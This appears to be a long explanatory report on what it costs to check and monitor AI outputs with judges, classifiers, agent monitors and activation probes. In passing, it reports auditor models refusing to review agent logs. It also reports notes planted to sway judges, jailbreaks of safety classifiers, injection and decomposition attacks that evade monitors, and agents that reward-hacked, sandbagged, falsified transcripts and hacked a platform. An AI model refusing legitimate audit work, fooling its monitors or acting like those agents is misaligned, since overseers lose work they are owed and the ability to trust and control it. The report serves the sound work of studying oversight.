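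Much of the gap on hard questions comes from reasoning rather than size. Subramanian ran a small Alibaba model, Qwen3.5-4B, as a judge on JudgeBench. It scored 65.6% without reasoning and 84.0% with up to 4,000 reasoning tokens, almost the same as the much larger GPT-5.6 without reasoning (84.4%). GPT-5.6 scored 93.1% with reasoning. At the guard model's prices in the worked example, 4,000 tokens of reasoning would cost only about 12% of the request's cost. The delay is a bigger obstacle, since the small model took a median of 117 seconds per judgment on a laptop.

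A company can also pay for the reasoning once per question and reuse it for every candidate answer. In Subramanian's experiments, GPT-5.6 wrote a short reference answer to each question, and a cheap judge then checked whether each candidate agreed with it. This raised 11 of 14 decision models above 90% on JudgeBench. With 16 candidates per question, one reference and 16 Jev calls cost $0.0051, while having GPT-5.6 reason about every candidate cost $0.0827. The difference in accuracy was within the margin of error.

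That 16-fold saving wouldn't apply to checking a single live reply. At the fee Li and colleagues measured, 16 Jev calls cost less than a tenth of a cent, so most of the $0.0051 was spent on the reference answer. To check one reply, the company has to pay for a second model to answer the question again. The method also needs a question with a definite answer. On a broader test, RewardBench 2, adding the reference reduced Jev's accuracy from 81.7% to 75.4%.

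### Favouritism and manipulation

Judges may prefer answers from their own model family, which matters when a provider checks its models with smaller versions of them. A judge from a strong family may also favour that family's answers because they are better, so Awuni and colleagues held the answers fixed and changed the judge. Answers from the Yi family, for example, received 49.7% of the available support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three judges. Every family's answers received more support from their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Familiarity may explain much of this difference, since judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

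Other measurements are smaller or mixed. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that two judges favoured their own family by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a third marked its family down by 2.8. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant family effect in a multilingual test. On medical questions, however, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges who had written each answer unexpectedly reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names is not much of a remedy. All of these studies rank or score answers, so they don't measure how many more bad answers a judge would accept from its own family. A company needs that figure if its check accepts or rejects answers.

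An answer can also contain text aimed at the judge. Subramanian added a "note to the evaluator" to the wrong answer in each pair. The note reversed 2.3% of GPT-5.6's correct verdicts and, among three decision models, 23.3% of Jev's, 49.0% of Mercury-Decide's and none of DReX-Max's. A low price therefore doesn't by itself make a judge vulnerable to such notes. A company would have to test each judge for this, because in live use a hostile user or the checked model can influence the text the judge reads.

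### Panels of judges

A panel costs the sum of its members' fees and, like a vote among different models, helps only if their errors differ. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three fast, low-priced language models that write out an explanation. They used 5,003 judgments of essays, dialogues, chemistry answers and chatbot replies, all with human labels. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much, but were significantly more accurate than either decision model in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

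The judges also made the same mistakes. Where Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models gave the same verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three companies made the same errors too. Some of these apparent errors may be disagreements about how strictly to grade, since most judges gave lower ratings than the human raters. Either way, adding judges like these to a panel would rarely change the panel's verdict.

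In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) built a panel of three models from different companies to check claims against documents, and counted evidence against a claim only if two of them agreed. They tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 29,320 claims that people labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Its score, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims caught.

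The panel scored 79.5%, about two points above each of its two cheap members. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it scored 80.0%, and its third member, a frontier model, scored 79.6% alone. That difference is within the margin of error. The panel used the frontier model on about four claims in five, so it probably didn't save much money.

Panels look more useful for replacing an expensive judge than for outperforming one. Hobbs and Hinson cite RAIM, a system that combines ten open-weight judges of 4 to 9 billion parameters using learned weights. It scored about 2.9 points below a frontier judge at about 1/64 of the inference price.

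### When a weaker judge can check a stronger model

A weaker judge can be useful when it is given the evidence. Jev nearly matched GPT-6 Astra on HaluEval because the task was to compare an answer with a passage. Without a source, a judge must rely on knowledge from its training. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found that models that hallucinate less are also better at locating hallucinations in text. This suggests that a judge with less knowledge than the model it checks will miss many of that model's hallucinations.

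The gap between Jev and GPT-6 Astra also depends on how hard the errors are to judge. Li and colleagues sorted questions by how many of 13 other judges got them wrong. On questions that none got wrong, Jev and GPT-6 Astra were both right more than 99% of the time. On those that six to nine got wrong, Jev was 15 points behind. If the model being checked is stronger, it presumably makes fewer of the easy mistakes, so a larger share of its errors would be ones that a cheap judge handles badly.

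A judge whose accuracy stays the same becomes less useful as the model it checks improves. The two cheap members of Hobbs and Hinson's panel each caught about 67% of unsupported claims (the detection rate) and wrongly flagged about 11% of supported ones (the false-alarm rate). The table applies those rates to 1,000 claims from two hypothetical models.

| | 5% of claims unsupported | 1% of claims unsupported |
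|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims caught | 34 of 50 | 7 of 10 |
| Good claims flagged | 105 of 950 | 109 of 990 |
| False alarms per error caught | 3 | 16 |
| Error rate after removing flagged claims | 1.9% | 0.4% |

The judge removes two thirds of the errors and costs the same to run in both cases. But with the better model, a company would discard 109 good claims to remove 7 bad ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad claim does, so it could make sense for drug doses but not for restaurant tips.

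### Distilling a judge

Distillation moves most of the cost of judging from individual requests to a single training run. A company collects typical answers and has a large judge, or an ensemble of judges, label them. It then trains a small model to reproduce the labels, tests it on examples labelled by people, and runs only the small model in live use.

*How2Everything* (2026) used GPT-5 to judge whether step-by-step instructions contained a failure, at about $15 per 7,000 examples. It then trained a smaller model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 8B, on 73,000 of GPT-5's verdicts. At that price, the verdicts cost about $156. A service that used GPT-5 to check a million answers a day would spend that much in under two hours. Training and testing the smaller model cost extra, but a busy service would recover those costs quickly too.

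LinkedIn uses a distilled judge in production to assess search results rather than chatbot answers. In *SAGE*, Le, Lu and colleagues (2026) started with OpenAI's o3 as the judge and a written policy on what makes a job or profile relevant to a search. They revised the policy and corrected mistaken human labels until the judge's agreement with the labels rose from 0.67 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The distilled judge costs 92 times less to run than its teacher, and LinkedIn uses it to produce more than 10 million labels a day.

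The saving is smaller if the small judge still writes out its reasons. *BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that rating 100,000 chat sessions cost $124 with Alibaba's large Qwen3-Max and $34 with M-Prometheus, a 14-billion-parameter judge fine-tuned to write feedback. An ordinary model of the same size cost $28.

### Weaver

Weaver shows how much distillation can save when the teacher takes a lot of compute to run. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2025), Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question. Weaver scored every answer with 33 imperfect verifiers and returned the one most likely to be correct. The verifiers were open models with up to 72 billion parameters. Some were judges, and the others were reward models, which output only a score.

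Simply averaging the scores works poorly because bad verifiers count as much as good ones. Weaver turns each score into a yes or no, drops the least useful verifiers and weights the others by their estimated accuracy. If Y = 1 means that an answer is correct and s₁ to sₘ are the verdicts, the probability that it is correct is

P(Y = 1 | s₁, …, sₘ) = P(Y = 1) · Π P(sᵢ | Y = 1) / P(s₁, …, sₘ).

Suppose half of all answers are correct. One verifier that is right 90% of the time accepts an answer, and two that are each right 60% of the time reject it. The odds that the answer is correct are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1, a probability of 80%, but a simple majority vote would reject it.

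It is hard to know each verifier's accuracy without thousands of labelled answers. Weaver estimates it from how often pairs of verifiers agree, and uses a labelled sample of 1% of the questions to estimate how often answers are correct. If verifiers err independently, two accurate ones will agree more often than two poor ones, and the observed rates of agreement are enough to calculate their accuracies. Independence is doubtful, given how often Rao and Callison-Burch's judges repeated each other's mistakes. Verifiers that make the same mistakes also agree, so the method can overestimate their accuracy.

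It still worked well on the benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy over four tests of maths, science and general knowledge.

| Method | Answers per question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1 | 68.4% |
| The model checks its own answers | 100 | 66.9% |
| Average of ten leading reward models | 100 | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 100 | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 100 | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice among the answers | 100 | 91.9% |

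Self-checking did worse than taking the first answer, while a weighted ensemble that included many models smaller than the generator recovered most of the possible gain. A weak judge can therefore help a stronger model if it is one of many and its judgments are weighted by their reliability.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that the full system, which runs all the verifiers, uses 35.35 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of operations) per question, while the distilled one uses 1.01. If both totals include writing the 100 answers, as their other figures suggest, verification in the full system took roughly 34 times as much compute as generation.

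A model of about 400 million parameters, trained to reproduce Weaver's combined score, kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and added 0.57% to the compute needed to write the answers. The reported 99.97% saving in compute compared with the full Weaver covers verification alone. With generation included, the saving is about 97%, because the system still has to write 100 answers to every question.

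The small model needs plenty of examples from the task it will check. It scored 71.8% on GPQA Diamond when trained on 80% of the data, compared with 73.2% for the full system, but 42.6% when trained on 5%, which is no better than taking the first answer. The training and test questions also came from the same benchmark, so the 98.2% doesn't show how the model would do on other kinds of questions.

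### Small fact-checkers

Checking whether a document supports a claim is a narrower job than the one Weaver's student does, and small models have done it well for longer. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a 770-million-parameter model for this task. Real examples of subtle errors were scarce, so its developers had GPT-4 create them. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported the fact only when combined, then a document that contained both. Without one of those sentences, the document no longer supported the claim. A second procedure removed sentences from real documents.

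On the original LLM-AggreFact benchmark, MiniCheck scored 74.7% and GPT-4 scored 75.3%. Checking the 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4, or about $0.02 and $8 per thousand claims. The price of checking claims with a frontier model has hardly changed since. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reports a cost of $8.93 per thousand claims for GPT-6 Astra and about $0.05 for Jev, which is 187 times less. The two were statistically tied in accuracy.

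Jev and GPT-6 Astra tied, but Jev accepted 23% of the unsupported claims while GPT-6 Astra accepted 14%, a difference that matters for safety. Jev made up for it by rejecting fewer good claims.

Accuracy has improved slowly. *HalluGuard* (2025) listed a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck at 77.4%, level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 77.2%. Hobbs and Hinson report that by November 2026 the best single model on the public leaderboard, with 27 billion parameters, had reached 79.5%, and a 9-billion-parameter model from the same series had scored 77.8%. Flaws in the benchmark may partly limit these scores. *FaithLens* (2025) cites an analysis of LLM-AggreFact and a similar dataset that found 9.1% of the examples ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled.

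The number of checks can matter more than the price of each. A biography of 110 to 150 words can contain 26 to 41 separate facts, and checking each one against five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. At the prices above, that would cost more than a dollar with GPT-6 Astra. Even with Jev, it would cost 0.6 to 1 cent, which is more than the cost of generating the biography at $15 per million tokens. Checking whole sentences is cheaper, and the MiniCheck experiments suggest that it lowers scores only slightly. In those experiments, splitting claims into separate facts doubled the cost of using GPT-4 to $212 and raised its score by only 0.3 points.

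### Written policies instead of training

A distilled checker applies the rules used to label its training data. If a company changes its rules, it has to produce new labels and train the checker again. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models avoid this by taking the policy as input each time, along with the text to classify. The company using them writes the policy and can set the amount of reasoning to low, medium or high.

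OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested the two models on texts that fell under several policies at once, counting a result as correct only if the model got every policy right. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. GPT-5 with reasoning scored 43.2%, and the larger model's counterpart without training to read policies scored 32.5%. OpenAI's internal version, Safety Reasoner, did best at 52.2%. The policy training therefore helped a lot, but even Safety Reasoner got at least one policy wrong on nearly half the texts.

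OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering them for more complex risks. Checking content with a model like gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and compute-intensive, so OpenAI screens content with smaller classifiers before using Safety Reasoner.

With a 2,000-token policy and 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the smaller model would add 5.4% to the cost of the request in the worked example, instead of 1.4%. That is still cheap compared with an expensive model, but it is about four times as much for every request.

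Retraining can be inexpensive if the teacher is a language model that can read the new policy. At the GPT-5 price in *How2Everything*, relabelling 73,000 examples would cost about another $156. The larger problem is that the old rules stay in force while the company retrains and tests the checker. In the meantime, the company could use a model that reads the policy, then distil it once the policy has settled.

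### Shifted data and inherited errors

Small checkers can fail on material unlike their training data, even when the rules stay the same. *PremiseCheck* (2026) tried to find factual errors in scientific peer reviews by checking their statements against the reviewed papers. When its developers replaced Jev with the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, the system's score fell from 63.0 to 54.0, on a scale where guessing scores 50. Peer reviews are hard for any checker, as the 63.0 shows, but the switch to MiniCheck removed most of the system's advantage over guessing.

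Sun and colleagues found something similar in Alibaba's chat traffic. M-Prometheus, which was trained mostly on English data, agreed with human experts less than an ordinary model of the same size did (0.49 against 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement). The ordinary model was from a newer generation, which may explain part of the difference. A small checker's output may not show that the traffic has changed, so the company has to keep labelling fresh samples to find out.

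Distillation also passes on some of the teacher's mistakes. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) describes a small model trained on the recorded decisions of a large one. The large model agreed with itself only 72.7% of the time, yet the student outperformed it. This is possible because random errors partly cancel out over thousands of examples. Systematic errors don't cancel, so the student learns them as if they were part of the task.

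The distilled judge in *How2Everything* agreed with its teacher, GPT-5, on 90.5% of a test set and with the majority of human annotators on 80.5%. A company that measured only agreement with the teacher would overestimate its checker's accuracy. Using GPT-5 to audit the small judge wouldn't reveal the errors the two models share, and the results of Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that a judge from another company would miss many of them too.

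## Monitoring live traffic and long agent runs

A monitor looking for misuse or misbehaviour has to cover all or most of the traffic, because the company doesn't know beforehand which conversations are harmful. With a judge, the company can choose which answers to check, for example tax advice but not small talk. If a monitor catches 95% of the harmful requests it checks but checks only a tenth of the traffic, it catches 9.5% of all harmful requests. Somebody who sent 20 harmful requests would still have an 86% chance of being flagged at least once, so partial coverage can expose persistent misuse but can't reliably stop a single request.

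Harmful cases are also rare, so a monitor uses nearly all of its compute reading harmless text. When an agent works for hours or days, the record of its reasoning, its actions and their results may run to millions of tokens. Sometimes the monitor can detect harm only by considering many steps together.

### Screening chat traffic

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a monitor that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the user's input and another checks Claude's output. To train them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of principles defining which content is allowed (such as recipes for mustard) and which is forbidden (such as recipes for mustard gas). Claude then generated many prompts and replies of each kind, including imitations of known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training).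 Anthropic trained the classifiers on these examples, adding harmless queries from a contractor so that they would block fewer innocent users.

Anthropic first tested a prototype against human attackers. It invited outsiders to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that worked on all ten. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless queries and used so much compute that it might not have been practical to deploy.

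The 23.7% overhead is for a later version of the classifiers, which uses less compute than the one people attacked for 3,000 hours. Anthropic tested the later version on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts, of which 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them, but automated attacks are a weaker test than determined people. In a week-long public demo in February 2025, four people got answers to all eight questions about chemical weapons, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The demo was easier than a real attack because an automated grader told participants whether they had succeeded and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout.

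The later version refused harmless queries in 19 more of the 5,000 conversations Anthropic sampled, a rise of 0.38 percentage points that could be due to chance.

OpenAI's figure of up to 16% of total compute for safety reasoning is a poor guide to how much compute the same monitoring uses a year after a launch. When the company launches a model, it often begins with stricter policies and gives Safety Reasoner, its internal policy-reading model, a relatively large amount of compute. It then adjusts the policies as it learns what the risks are in practice. Compute use also depends on the type of product. For images and for the video generator Sora 2, Safety Reasoner evaluates outputs step by step so that it can block unsafe ones in real time.

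Like the guard model in the worked example, the classifiers add a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model. One public estimate put their overhead on Claude Opus 4 at about 4%, and possibly as much as 10%. It started from an overhead of roughly 20% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and assumed that the classifiers stayed the same size. Opus 4's price was five times as high, which gives 4%, but if it cost only twice as much to run, the overhead would be 10%. Starting from 23.7% instead would give 4.7% and 11.9%.

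### Rereading an agent's history

In a short chat, a monitor can read the prompt and the reply once. An agent keeps adding messages, so the company has to decide how much of the history the monitor should reread at each check. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a formula for the cost of monitoring one run. In the notation used for judges, it is

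cost = pᵢₙ · Σ V(t) + pₒᵤₜ · S · Σ O(t),

where both sums cover every point t at which the monitor makes a check. V(t) is the number of tokens it reads at that point, O(t) is the number it writes for one verdict, and S is the number of verdicts it averages. S multiplies only the output because several verdicts can share one reading of the history.

Suppose a run has 100 messages of 1,000 tokens each. A monitor that reads each message on its own reads 100,000 tokens in total. If it rereads the whole history after each new message, it reads 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 100,000. The total is 1,000 × (100 × 101)/2, or about 5 million tokens.

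| What the monitor reads | 100 messages | 200 messages | Reading cost for 100 messages at $3 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each message once | 100,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens | $0.30 |
| Whole history, every tenth message | 550,000 tokens | 2.1 million tokens | $1.65 |
| Whole history, every message | 5.05 million tokens | 20.1 million tokens | $15.15 |

Doubling the length of the run doubles the cost of reading each message once, but roughly quadruples the cost of rereading everything.

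At the cache prices given earlier, prompt caching would cut the cost of rereading from $15.15 to $1.86, but only if the checks follow one another quickly enough to keep the history in the cache. Short verdicts add little to the cost. At $15 per million tokens, 100 verdicts of 100 tokens cost $0.15, or $0.75 if the monitor averages five verdicts for each check.

The growth is also smaller relative to the agent's own cost, because the agent rereads its history at every step too. A monitor that uses the same model, reads the same history at the same steps and has the same caching adds about 100% to the agent's input cost, however long the run is. Without caching, the monitor's input would cost about eight times as much as that of an agent with caching. Using a cheaper model saves more than caching does. At the guard model's price of $0.075 per million input tokens, rereading the full history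 at every step without caching would cost 38 cents.

Checking less often saves money but delays detection. Pramod and colleagues measured the window a monitor has to act, from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until it carries out the harmful goal. In decomposition attacks, where the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent, the median window was 10 messages. In prompt injections, where the agent obeys a malicious instruction in something it reads, such as an email, the median was 2. A monitor that checked every tenth message would run during a two-message window about one time in five.

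### What more expensive monitoring buys

Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts, including attacks, harmless runs and refusals. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 10% of harmless runs, then measured its detection rate and the share of harmful runs in which the first flag fell inside the window for action. The four monitors in the table all ran on Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a small open-weight model from Google.

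| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposition: caught | Decomposition: caught in the window | Injection: caught | Injection: caught in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message only | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Whole history, overall intent | 96% | 17% | none within the 10% limit | none within the 10% limit |
| Whole history, current action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotes selected from the history | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

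Harmful decomposition runs averaged 30 messages in one part of the benchmark and 42 in another. If all messages were the same length, rereading the history at every message would take roughly 16 to 22 times as many tokens as reading each message once. The monitor that used the history to judge the agent's current action caught 16 percentage points more of these attacks than the one that saw only the current message.

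Changing the monitor's instructions made an even larger difference and cost almost nothing. When asked to rate the overall intent of the conversation, the monitor could not get below a 63% false-alarm rate on injections, because the malicious instruction was still present in harmless runs where the agent ignored it. The monitor caught nearly every injection within the 10% limit when it rated the agent's actions instead.

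The low figures for catching decomposition attacks inside the window are mostly due to early flags rather than late ones. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags, and 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing email that the agent had not yet sent. Many companies would want an alarm at that stage. However, the figures use thresholds chosen with hindsight. With thresholds fixed in advance, the share of decomposition attacks caught in the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

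Longer reasoning by the monitor was a poor use of money. In four prompt designs, asking Gemma to reason step by step before scoring took 49 to 80 times as many output tokens and raised AUC by 0.013 to 0.036. (AUC is the probability that a monitor rates a random harmful run as more suspicious than a random harmless one.) With Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, the same change took 38 to 113 times as many output tokens and lowered AUC slightly in every design. In one design, output rose from 156 to 17,577 tokens per run, which at $15 per million tokens raises the cost from about a quarter of a cent to 26 cents. The monitor saw only messages from the user and from tools in these tests, so reasoning might help more when it also reads the agent's actions.

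Whether a small model is good enough depends on the attack. Across a series of Qwen3.5 models, monitors that read the whole history kept an AUC of at least 0.90 on the main set of decomposition attacks, even with 2 billion parameters. On injections, the AUC of the monitor that judged the agent's actions fell from 0.98 with 27 billion parameters to 0.81 with 2 billion. Ready-made guard models were also weaker on injections. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 83% of the main decomposition attacks but only 49% of injections, while Alibaba's Qwen3Guard caught 69% and 24%. These models classify text by its subject, and their categories don't include an agent obeying somebody other than its user.

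As with panels of judges, a company that can afford several monitors should probably make them different. Pramod and colleagues cite a finding by Koran and colleagues that three diverse monitors improve detection 2.4 times as much as three copies of the same monitor.

All these detection rates are probably higher than a company would see against a capable opponent. A single Gemma model wrote most of the benchmark's text, including the results of the agents' actions, and the attackers could not adapt to the monitor. SLEIGHT-Bench, another benchmark that Pramod and colleagues cite, uses attacks designed to evade detection. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a monitor using Claude Opus 4.6 failed to catch 20 of the 40 attacks in any of ten trials, so a more expensive model doesn't by itself solve the problem.

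### False alarms and review

A 10% false-alarm rate would be unworkable for most live services, since a million harmless runs would produce 100,000 alarms. A low rate is harder to achieve on long runs because the monitor can raise a false alarm at every check. If each check had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, a run with 100 checks would have a 9.5% chance of at least one. Keeping the rate for the whole run at 1% would require a rate of about 0.01% per check.

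Some alarms concern requests that the agent was about to refuse anyway. Pramod and colleagues took harmful runs and replaced the agent's first harmful step with a refusal. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these runs on most models, compared with no more than 10% of ordinary harmless runs. Earlier messages triggered the flags, before the agent had done anything that counted as harmful. A company might still want to know about such a user, but reviewing the alarm takes time without preventing any harm.

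In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested how well models find misbehaviour in agent transcripts that human reviewers had labelled for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score, and around 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Most of the sandbagging was artificial, because researchers had told the agents to fail and then edited that instruction out of the agents' reasoning.

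Two possible auditors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they kept METR's wording to keep the results comparable. A company planning to use a particular model as its monitor would have to test for such refusals first.

Suppose a company checks 10,000 agent runs a day and 1% of them involve sandbagging. At the rates Hall and Thompson found, the auditor would catch 80 of the 100 bad runs and flag 495 good ones, or about six false alarms for every bad run it caught. In the earlier example of chat screening, a person spent five minutes on each flag, but reading a million-token transcript in full at 240 words a minute would take about 50 hours. Reviewers would therefore have to rely on the passages the auditor pointed out, or on another model's summary.

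Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't suitable where a company must catch almost every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The estimate does need an accurate false-alarm rate. If q is the share of runs flagged, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then the share of bad runs is

(q − f) / (d − f).

In the example, the auditor flags 5.75% of runs, and the formula correctly gives 1% bad runs. But if the true false-alarm rate were 5.5% and the company still assumed 5%, the same 5.75% would lead it to estimate 1% when only 0.3% of runs were bad. For rare misbehaviour, a small error in f can therefore make the estimate several times too high or too low. The company would need people to review a sample of ordinary traffic to measure f well enough.

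### Reading the records after an incident

A company can also store agents' records and read them only when something has gone wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows what this can cost. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another organisation spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They used roughly $400,000 in API credits, or about $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided for free.

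Most of that money probably paid for work beyond a first reading. If the transcripts averaged 5 million tokens (an invented figure, since METR describes them only as extremely long), reading all of them once at $3 per million would cost about $20,000. Investigators have to reread the same records with new questions, and the models also write out their analysis. According to Hall and Thompson, OpenAI raised METR's limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then to 400 million. At $3 per million, reading at the final limit would cost $1,200 a minute.

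Even so, METR warned that it had delegated much of the work to "often-unreliable AI agents" and might have missed their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR had no protection against a deceptive analysis model. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

OpenAI's investigation is much larger. *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to search 50 petabytes of data for unintended activity by its agents. A Chinese news report, *旗下智能体频繁闯祸，OpenAI每天要烧掉超50万美元来调查* (IT之家, 2026), adds that OpenAI uses AI to screen the data and plans to increase the computing power. The review focuses on records of models accessing or changing websites and on actions involving passwords and other credentials.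 OpenAI estimates that one person reading without a break would need about 66 million years to get through all the data.

A rough calculation suggests that language models aren't reading all of it either. At four characters per token, 50 petabytes of plain text is about 12.5 quadrillion tokens. Even at the guard model's price, reading that once would cost about $940 million, or five years at $500,000 a day. OpenAI's costs may be lower than market prices, but it presumably has to use ordinary searches to discard most of the data before a model reads any.

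Monitoring the agents while they worked would have cost money too. OpenAI says its newer monitoring system uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors. This kind of monitoring gives a company a chance to stop an agent before it does damage, whereas a company that investigates later can only establish what happened.

### Paying for reasoning that a monitor can read

An agent's written reasoning often gives a monitor more evidence than its actions alone, because the agent may write down what it intends. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described a way to make this reasoning easier to monitor. A company can use a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a large model that reasons briefly but is about as capable. This raises the total inference cost, and the researchers called the increase the "monitorability tax".

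Suppose a large model priced at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens reads a 1,000-token prompt, reasons for 500 tokens and writes a 500-token reply. The request costs $0.018. A smaller model priced at $1 and $5 needs 4,000 tokens of reasoning to do equally well, so its request costs $0.0235, a tax of about 31%. The monitor must also read 3,500 more tokens, which costs about one cent at the larger model's input price or a fortieth of that at the guard model's price.

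If a company reported only the cost of running its monitor, that overhead figure would leave out the 31%, because the longer reasoning counts as part of the work being checked. Users would also wait longer for each reply, although a smaller model may generate tokens faster.

The tax is worth paying only if the visible reasoning reflects how the model reached its decision. Models can now do more without writing out their reasoning, including on problems that used to require long written working. The company may therefore pay for the extra tokens in a longer explanation that still omits information the monitor needs.

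## Probes that read the model's internal activity

A probe uses the internal activity that the model produces anyway, so it doesn't depend on the model's written reasoning. That activity may contain information that the visible text leaves out.

### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, and passes it to the next layer. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, for example, has 80 layers and activation vectors of 8,192 numbers. Many properties of a text, such as whether it describes violence, correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these vectors. The further a vector lies along that direction, the more likely the text is to have the property.

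A linear probe is a way of finding and using such a direction. Its developers collect examples labelled harmful or harmless, run them through the model, save the activations from one layer and fit one weight to each number in the vector. In live use, the probe then takes four steps:

1. Take the activation vector hₜ of each token t at the chosen layer.
2. Multiply each number in it by its learned weight and add up the results, which gives the token a score sₜ = w · hₜ + b.
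3. Combine (or "pool") the scores of all T tokens. The simplest way is to average them: S = (1/T) Σ sₜ.
4. Convert S to a number between 0 and 1 with σ(S) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and flag the text if the result is above a threshold.

The third step matters because averaging can hide harmful tokens in a long prompt. Suppose harmful tokens score 4 and harmless ones score −4. A 100-token prompt that is half harmful averages 0, but if the user adds 9,900 harmless tokens, the average falls to −3.96, close to the −4 of an entirely harmless prompt.

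One remedy is a moving average, Eₜ = 0.5sₜ + 0.5Eₜ₋₁, with the highest value of Eₜ as the score for the whole text. A short harmful passage then counts fully, however long the rest is. Another is an attention probe, which learns two sets of weights. One set (v) scores each token and the other (q) determines how much that score counts:

S = Σ aₜ(v · hₜ), where aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σⱼ exp(q · hⱼ).

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe that wrongly classified a prompt about a signal jammer as low-stakes. The word "jammer" got a high score, but the probe gave most weight to the words "research" and "purposes".

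### Counting the operations

A linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B needs 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions per token, or roughly 16,000 operations. A full model needs about two operations per parameter per token, so a separate guard model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 billion, about a million times as many as the probe.

The request in the worked example has 1,500 tokens, counting prompt and reply. Llama-3.3-70B would use about 210 trillion operations on it, the guard 24 trillion and the probe 25 million. By this count, the guard's overhead is 11% and the probe's is about 0.00001%. A hundred probes, each detecting something different, would add about 0.001%.

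### Probes against separate classifiers

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared probes with separate classifiers of several sizes. They trained both on about 70,000 prompts written by Claude, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The test set included about 4,000 dangerous questions in disguised forms and 2,500 prompts that people had used to get harmful replies from Claude. They scored each method on its detection rates at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%.

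The moving-average probe performed better than a classifier that used 2% of the guarded model's compute and worse than one that used 9%. The probe that averaged over all tokens performed worse than the smallest classifier, which used 0.6%. Cunningham and colleagues put either probe's compute at 0.1% of the guarded model's, but this figure is only illustrative because Anthropic keeps the details of its models secret.

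A stronger variant adds about one layer's worth of compute. The guarded model reads the prompt, followed by a question about whether the conversation contains harmful biological information. A retrained copy of the model's last layer then takes the activations from the layer below and completes the answer with "harmful" or "not". This variant did slightly better than a classifier with 25% overhead, at an illustrative overhead of 4.25%. Most of that probably comes from reading the appended question, since a probe that used the same question without a retrained layer had an overhead of 3%. Retraining more layers, up to 16, did not clearly improve the results.

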